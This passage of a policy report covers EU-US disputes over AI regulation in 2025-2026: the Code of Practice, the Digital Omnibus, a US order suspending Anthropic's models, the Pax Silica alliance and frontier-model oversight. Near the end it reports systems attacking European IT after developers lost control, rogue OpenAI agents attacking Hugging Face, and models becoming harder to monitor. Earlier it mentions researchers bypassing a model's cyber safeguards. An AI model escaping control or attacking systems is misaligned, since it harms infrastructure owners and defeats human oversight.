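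Regnier answered on 4 July that "there is no grace period, there is no pause", according to IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline*. The Commission published the Code on 10 July, and the duties began to apply on 2 August as planned. But companies that signed the Code got something very like a grace period. Until August 2026, the AI Office would treat signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith, according to Inside Global Tech's *AI Office Publishes Final Version of the Code of Practice* (2025).

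Kroet (2025) reported that about 26 companies signed the Code at first. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* later listed 21 full signatories. Eight are American, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and at least nine are European. According to TechInformed, Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and criticised the rest for "overreach". Meta refused to sign, and no Chinese company signed. Companies that did not sign must show in some other way that they comply with the Act, so whether Chinese providers are treated more leniently depends on how the AI Office enforces it.

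Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that the US administration had accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign the Code. The accusation is partly fair. Signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, and William Fry also questioned whether the Code was still truly voluntary. But Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter it preferred.

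### From the third draft to the final Code

Bertuzzi reported that Washington wanted a looser Code, more protection for trade secrets, and clarification of how the Code relates to EU copyright law. The third draft dates from March 2025, the month before the letter, so comparing it with the final text shows how much of this Washington got.

| Subject | Third draft, March 2025 | Final Code, July 2025 | Direction |
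|---|---|---|---|
| Commitments for models with systemic risk | 16 | 10 | Lighter |
| Sharing best practice on testing; research into stronger security | Included | Removed | Lighter |
| Information about training data obtained from others | Provider must seek it | Removed | Lighter |
| Copyright holders' machine-readable opt-outs | "Best efforts" to comply | Must comply | Stricter |
| Outside testing of models with systemic risk | Exemption possible for companies with in-house expertise | That exemption is gone; two others remain | Stricter |

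Inside Global Tech, a blog of the law firm Covington, describes the three lighter items, and the law firm Gilbert + Tobin noted the change on opt-outs. The human rights group WITNESS (2025) had complained in March that the third draft's rules on outside testing let companies rely on their own expertise. Despite Google's objection to third-party testing, the final text requires outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already judged safe or the company has searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

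So the safety chapter became shorter and simpler, as Washington wanted, while the copyright chapter mostly became stricter. Freshfields, another law firm, wrote that the final version "significantly raises the bar" on copyright. Andrews reports in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that Boniface de Champris of CCIA agreed that the copyright rules had got worse, and still found the Code too prescriptive.

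The drafters had also started simplifying the Code before the letter arrived. *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2025) described "streamlining" as one of the main aims. In the same month, the drafters removed "large-scale discrimination" from the risks that companies must manage, against the wishes of Brando Benifei and other lawmakers. Discrimination is not among the four risks specified in the final Code, which are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation.

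Lobbying by companies explains the late changes more directly than the letter does. In June, *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) said the Commission had given a few leading American companies privileged access. Benifei and other members of the European Parliament later complained that most providers had reportedly seen the full final draft, while the Parliament was not consulted on significant changes. They objected to last-minute cuts in public transparency and to weaker provisions on risk. Benifei said model providers had "obtained important concessions".

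An AI Office official had said in May that American companies did not seem to have changed their attitude to the Code after Trump took office (Kroet, 2025, *US companies still engaging with AI Code despite Trump, says EU official*). The official had an interest in saying so, but many of the companies' demands were older than the letter. The letter probably made officials take those demands more seriously, though no change in the final text can be traced to it alone.

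### The liability proposal

In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI liability directive to help people sue when an AI system harmed them. Under it, courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence, and in some cases would have presumed that a company's fault had caused the harm. On 11 February 2025, the day of Vance's speech, the Commission announced in its work programme that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement.

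The date proves little, though it made people suspicious. The Commission takes weeks to prepare a work programme, so it was not reacting to the speech Vance gave that day, and he did not mention the proposed directive. By then the directive had made little progress in more than two years. The EU had meanwhile extended its general product liability law to software, and some governments doubted that they needed a second law.

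Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, denied that American pressure was the reason and said the aim was to make Europe more competitive. The work programme gave a different explanation, though both could be true. The Commission may also have wanted to avoid a quarrel with a new American administration. But there were enough reasons in Europe to drop the directive, and of the three cases this one has the least evidence of American influence.

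### The Digital Omnibus on AI

The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, its largest change to the AI Act, on 19 November 2025, four and a half months after Regnier ruled out a pause. The Parliament and the member states approved it in June 2026, and it entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. This was six days before the main high-risk rules would have begun to apply.

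| Rules | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for general-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 | No change |
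| Enforcement of those duties | 2 August 2026 | No change |

The law also weakened an existing duty on companies to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. They now only have to take measures to support that understanding. The Act became stricter in other respects. From December 2026, it bans AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The AI Office gained exclusive power over most AI systems that a corporate group builds on its own general-purpose model, and the Commission gained powers over AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. Many of the companies subject to these powers are American.

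The official explanation for the delay is that the technical standards were late. Companies were supposed to use them to show that their high-risk systems met the law. Many countries had also not set up supervisory authorities. The Parliament and the Council concluded that keeping the old date would have raised costs without good reason. This explanation is convincing for the high-risk rules, and it also explains why the dates stayed the same for general-purpose AI models, whose providers already had the Code. It does not explain why lawmakers weakened the duty on staff training, which they justified by the burden on smaller firms.

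The wider push for simplification began before Trump's return. The Council of the EU's announcement *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) traces it to two 2024 reports by the former Italian prime ministers Enrico Letta and Mario Draghi. Draghi's report was about closing the innovation gap with Europe's competitors. EU leaders asked for action on both reports in October 2024, and in November they called for a "simplification revolution".

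European industry then influenced the details. IAPP's *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms* describes how negotiations on the Omnibus broke down in spring 2026 over AI built into products. German Chancellor Friedrich Merz wanted looser rules for industrial AI, and Siemens wanted an end to "double regulation", in which a machine must comply with both the AI Act and an older product law. In the final deal, lawmakers removed machinery from the Act's direct scope. None of this was an American demand, and it did little for the developers of the largest models.

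Critics nevertheless saw the deal as Europe caving in to Big Tech, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Council, Parliament agree to water down AI Act*. The EU AI Act Newsletter reported that Germany's Social Democrats had warned the changes would benefit foreign companies more than European ones. The delay did give American firms that sell high-risk systems more time, and it partly met the US Mission's April 2025 request to pause the whole Act. By contrast, DLA Piper (2026) concluded that the law neither suspended the Act nor amounted to wholesale deregulation.

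The United States could have influenced Europe without threats. CEPA asked in 2025 whether Europe's talk of a pause was a "Washington effect", in which European leaders feared falling behind a less regulated United States. Businesses had complained that red tape made it harder to compete with American and Asian rivals. This kind of influence probably played a part, but Draghi was already worried about the competitive gap while Biden was president.

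The case that direct US pressure shaped the proposal is weaker. Lutnick offered lower steel tariffs for looser digital rules on 24 November 2025, five days after the Commission had published its proposal, so his offer cannot have prompted it. Earlier threats could have, but a Commission trying to satisfy Washington would more likely have eased the rules for general-purpose AI models, which the US Mission had singled out. The Commission left those rules in force and gave the AI Office more power over the companies that make the models. Washington also did not treat the Omnibus as a concession that merited lower tariffs. In October 2026, three months after the law took effect, it was still refusing to lower the steel tariffs, and its demand was about the DMA.

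## Access to American models, alliance terms and oversight in 2026

The EU and the US had argued mostly about what American companies had to do in Europe, but in June 2026 they also began to argue about what Europeans could get from those companies. On 12 June Anthropic switched off its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, after an order from the US Commerce Department. Less than two weeks later the EU joined an American alliance on AI supply chains. In the autumn they disagreed over a wider version of that alliance and over who should oversee the most capable systems.

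### The order of 12 June

Anthropic had released both models three days earlier. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5, built on the same underlying model, had fewer safeguards. Only a few trusted organisations in a programme called Project Glasswing could use it, for defensive security work.

The order was an "is-informed letter", a private notice telling one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national in the United States, including its own employees. The order took effect at once, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Although Lutnick had not ordered a complete shutdown, Anthropic therefore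 cut off all customers, including Americans, from both models. Its older models stayed available.

Lutnick feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could obtain the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The immediate cause was a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software vulnerabilities. An administration official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its defences, perhaps within weeks. That is a sensible reason for a short delay, because a tool that finds flaws quickly helps attackers most before the flaws are fixed.

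Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them too. It later reported that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could reproduce the one working attack in Amazon's report. Anthropic is not neutral, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts supported its position, and the case against Fable 5 looks weak on the public evidence. The case for caution with Mythos 5 is stronger, since Anthropic itself says that the model finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts.

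The legal basis was also doubtful. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the department had never treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. For years it had also advised companies that letting someone use software remotely, without handing over the code, was not an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued to strike down the order. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He said other departments had not conducted a review because none was required (S&P Global, 2026).

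Access came back in stages.

| Date | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | General public | A small group of trusted organisations |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | More than 100 approved US companies and agencies |
| 1 July | General public, worldwide | Approved US organisations; talks about other partners continuing |

Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that it said blocked Amazon's technique in over 99 per cent of cases. The company also promised the US government early access to future models, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards), and staff and computing power for joint research. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick, in his letter of 26 June, had reserved the right to revise the licence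 requirements if circumstances changed. European governments got no assurance against another cut-off.

### "Not a security risk"

Replying for the Commission on 14 June, spokesman Thomas Regnier accepted that the new models raised serious cybersecurity concerns but said that emergency measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Foo and Bayer, 2026, *EU Commission looking at practical consequences of Anthropic decision, spokesperson says*). The next day Henna Virkkunen called Europe "an economic opportunity, not a security risk" (Xinhua, 2026, *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut*).

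Lutnick's order explicitly restricted access by nationality, whereas the EU laws that Washington had long complained about affected American firms without naming them. The order treated a German bank's security team the same way as a Russian spy. But an exemption for Europeans would probably not have kept Fable 5 running, because Anthropic would still have had to tell Germans from Russians among its users. The Commission's complaint is stronger for Mythos 5, whose users were a short list of known organisations that could easily have included European ones. When Lutnick allowed the model back on 26 June, the approved organisations were American.

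On 1 July the Commission was still seeking access to Mythos through Project Glasswing. Regnier told Axios that in the meantime it could use an OpenAI security model, GPT-5.5-Cyber (*Trump puts allies on notice*, 2026).

Regnier and Virkkunen used the episode to argue for "technological sovereignty", meaning less dependence on foreign suppliers. *AI takes centre stage at G7* (Bertuzzi, 2026) described the order as confirming Europeans' long-standing fear of an American "kill switch". The Commission was promoting its Technological Sovereignty Package, announced in June, which included plans to build advanced chips and AI infrastructure inside the EU. Virkkunen wanted legislators to adopt such measures quickly.

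The cut-off is good evidence that Europe depends on American suppliers, but a European substitute is still hard to build. European AI companies have fallen behind and the continent lacks large data centres and power generation, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. Member states also disagree about how far to reduce this dependence. France has committed to replacing American technology, while Poland and other eastern countries are reluctant to loosen ties with Washington, often for defence reasons.

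The order may also have damaged the administration's effort to get allies to build on American AI. GPPi's *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026) describes the administration's programme to sell them complete packages. A customer who has lost a product overnight has a reason to keep a second supplier, even an inferior one.

### Joining Pax Silica

While Anthropic's models were offline, EU governments were deciding whether to join Pax Silica, an American alliance to secure the supply chains behind AI. Seven countries signed its declaration in December 2025, and it had 25 signatories by August 2026, according to ITIF (2026), a Washington think tank. Members agree to cooperate on critical minerals, energy, semiconductors, advanced manufacturing and AI infrastructure. They hope to depend less on vulnerable suppliers, which in practice mostly means China.

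The declaration is a statement of intent rather than a treaty. When reporters asked Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state who leads the alliance, what members would have to do, he mentioned information sharing and gave few other details. Julia Hess of the Berlin think tank Interface told Science|Business in early 2026 that it looked like "a largely symbolic gesture".

The EU was outside the alliance at that point. During the crisis over Greenland, Helberg spoke of "real material policy and philosophical differences" with Europe over software and AI, and said members had to be "fundamentally aligned" with the United States on geopolitics. But the alliance had an obvious gap without the Netherlands, home of ASML, the only maker of the machines needed for the most advanced chips.

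Decode39's *Why Europe is joining Pax Silica* reports that EU ambassadors authorised the Commission to sign the Pax Silica declaration after months of American pressure. The Commission announced its signature on 25 June, arguing that the alliance would make chip supplies more secure, improve coordination with partners and create openings for European business (*Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). It had also wanted governments to join as a bloc instead of one by one, which would presumably give them more weight with Washington. Germany, the Netherlands and Greece also joined in their own right.

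France was the most vocal sceptic. The Next Web's *The EU signs up to Pax Silica* describes the French view that the alliance was an attempt to colonise Europe and contradicted the EU's own sovereignty agenda. Helberg, according to Brussels Report, argued that "digital sovereignty" leads countries to spend money duplicating what their partners already have. This is a fair point about chip factories, which are enormously expensive, but it depends on the partner continuing to supply. Helberg was making the argument while Fable 5 was still switched off for everyone, including Europeans.

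Hess had thought Washington was pressing the EU to relax its rules as a condition of entry. The EU's recent approval of the Digital Omnibus may have helped it join, but it kept its duties for general-purpose AI models. The State Department put its views on regulation into a separate declaration, in which nearly three dozen countries favoured "pro-growth" policies over strict AI rules, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). A government could therefore, in principle, cooperate on minerals and chips without endorsing the American position on AI law.

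### The wider pact and "super intelligence"

By November the United States wanted to turn Pax Silica into a broader economic security pact. Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) reported that EU countries objected to vague definitions, the term "super intelligence" and the risk to their regulatory autonomy.

The quarrel over the term "super intelligence" had begun with an executive order of 29 September. Trump justified the new name by writing that the most advanced systems go well beyond copying separate parts of human thinking. But the order's definition of "super intelligence" covers everything that "artificial intelligence" already covered, from spam filters to Mythos. Washington then urged other governments to adopt the term. The International Monetary Fund's steering committee avoided the dispute in October, when its chair's statement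 referred to "advanced intelligence technologies".

Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a system smarter than humans in every area, which current systems are not. Bello (2026), in *Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI*, argues that if every system is already superintelligent, the word can no longer mark a point at which closer checks should begin. The EU's AI Act depends on such points, setting different duties for a hiring tool, a general-purpose model and a model with systemic risk. If EU governments promised to promote or protect "super intelligence", it would be unclear which of these they meant.

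A non-binding pact could not repeal the AI Act, but the Turnberry deal suggests that the concern about autonomy is reasonable, because even a vague promise can lead to complaints about a particular law. The deal's promise on digital trade barriers was also vague, and Washington still raised a DMA fine as a problem for the deal.

In mid-November the United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. It sets up five working groups to coordinate the protection of strategic technologies and critical infrastructure, and imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) also mentions a proposed $250 million fund, though it is unclear who will pay for it and monitor it. An EU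 signature remains unconfirmed. Only ten of the alliance's members, which number at least 25, signed at first, so European governments were probably not alone in their doubts. In *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), China's state-run Science and Technology Daily attacked the group as an "exclusive small circle".

### A pledge and a law

On the same day as the "super intelligence" order, technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves* (Euronews, 2026) points out that the pledge has no legal force, while the AI Act lets the EU fine the same companies. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the White House added deadlines on 3 December for Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX.

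| Item | White House Accord | AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Voluntary | Binding law; the Code is one way to comply |
| Who is covered | Companies that agree to it | Every provider of a general-purpose AI model on the EU market |
| Work inside the company | Safety teams by 31 December 2026 | Testing for and reducing serious dangers, for models with systemic risk; duty in force since August 2025 |
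| Outside checks | Auditors hired by 31 December 2026 | Outside evaluators for models with systemic risk, with two exemptions |
| Standards for internal controls | Minimum standards due by 31 January 2027 | Detailed in the Code since July 2025 |
| Serious incidents | No December deadline | Reports required for models with systemic risk |
| Copyright and training data | No December deadline | Copyright policy and public summary of training data |
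| Penalty | None | Fines; enforcement powers since August 2026 |

The Accord covers less and came later, but it might give regulators a kind of outside check that Europe lacks. In an open letter, civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell complained that the AI Act's most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about things such as computing power and test results. An independent auditor with access to the company could do some of that work if it published its findings. Meta, which stayed out of the EU's Code, is also taking part in the Accord.

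Washington favours pledges, arguing that licensing and heavy rules would slow innovation and favour the largest laboratories. Pledges are also much faster to introduce, since the AI Act took more than three years to pass. However, the American system is less voluntary than it looks. An executive order of 2 June set up a process for companies to show frontier models to the government up to 30 days before release. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they ignore it. The threat of another export order may frighten companies more than a European fine, because an order can take a product off the market within hours. Companies also have less protection against such an order, since the AI Act's duties are public and apply to all providers, whereas Lutnick acted through a private letter to one.

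### Virkkunen and the Carolina Principles

At a meeting of G20 ministers in North Carolina in September, the White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios launched the Carolina Principles, which urge governments not to create new AI rules or regulators. He said policymakers "should not treat every emerging technology as a first-of-its-kind policy ...". On this view, existing laws can deal with most harms, and a special regulator for AI would mainly add cost.

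Virkkunen replied at the same meeting that the United States was getting similar protections anyway. She said that Europe regulates in advance, while American rules often come from court cases, in addition to the hundreds of AI rules that states have passed. Stan (2026), in *EU tech chief says AI guardrails are coming to the US anyway*, compared her claim with news from the previous weeks. In August, Meta had settled with 51 attorneys general, agreeing to block teenagers from Facebook and Instagram overnight and limit them to two hours a day. On 31 August, the Commission had designated ChatGPT a very large search engine, which put it under the DSA's strictest rules.

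The settlement supports Virkkunen on children's safety online, where both sides want platforms to change their products. It is weaker evidence about AI models, because courts usually act after someone has been hurt and a settlement binds only the company that signs it. Court action and settlements are not much use against a model that could help shut down a power grid, where the aim is to find the danger before release. State laws can fill part of this gap, but they vary by state.

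### Incidents, and the search for a global agreement

On 1 September the Commission sent its first requests for information under the AI Act to more than 30 AI providers, mostly about safety and copyright. In November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, after both had been involved in safety incidents that made headlines worldwide. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in their risk assessment and security. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

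These questions show a practical advantage of a binding law, since the Commission does not depend on the companies' goodwill for an answer. But the Commission has still only asked questions, and the signatories of the open letter want it to use its stronger powers, from evaluating models itself to imposing fines and removing models from the market. They referred to capable systems that had attacked European IT systems after their developers lost control of them. Bello points out that European enforcement is also limited because the most capable models are often unreleased, so outsiders may know little about them. She wants Canada and the EU to demand more visibility together.

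Virkkunen cited an attack by rogue OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as the kind of international incident likely to happen again. The Commission is therefore seeking a global agreement through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. It had failed to persuade Trump. But according to Uuk's summary of a Financial Times report, Brussels saw a new opening after Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, partly because voters were concerned about AI and data centres. Von der Leyen said working with Congress offered a chance to discuss global governance, though it would take time.

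The hope seems premature. Congress can hold hearings and pass domestic laws, subject to Trump's veto, but it can't negotiate an international agreement for him. His administration spent September asking other governments not to create new rules. A stricter American law would help the EU indirectly, by giving the two sides similar legal duties as a basis for an agreement.

### Convergence without trust

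Mark Scott describes 2026 as a year in which policies move closer while trust collapses, and his account fits the dispute over oversight best. Washington now wants early testing and outside auditors for frontier models, similar to measures in the AI Act and the Code, but it wants other governments to leave such matters to companies. Scott points to similar agreement on children's safety and Google's app store, and says policymakers privately admit how much they still have in common.

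Scott is less convincing on the cause of the distrust. He treats Trump's failed attempt to annex Greenland as the turning point because it made European officials doubt that an ally would respect their territory. This doubt probably explains why they read the June order as a threat rather than a clumsy security measure. But von der Leyen had been promoting digital sovereignty since 2024, and the order would have alarmed Brussels anyway because it cut off a product Europeans were using.

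Scott calls closer cooperation a "non-starter" in several areas of digital policy. Pax Silica is the hardest case for his argument, because the EU joined this American alliance within months of the Greenland crisis and while it was still protesting about Anthropic. Shared worry about China was apparently enough, as long as the commitments were loose. An EU delegation was also in the United States around 1 July to plan a regular dialogue on frontier models, chip supply chains and cybersecurity, much of which the Trade and Technology Council used to cover. Regnier set one condition, that the EU's "sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation".
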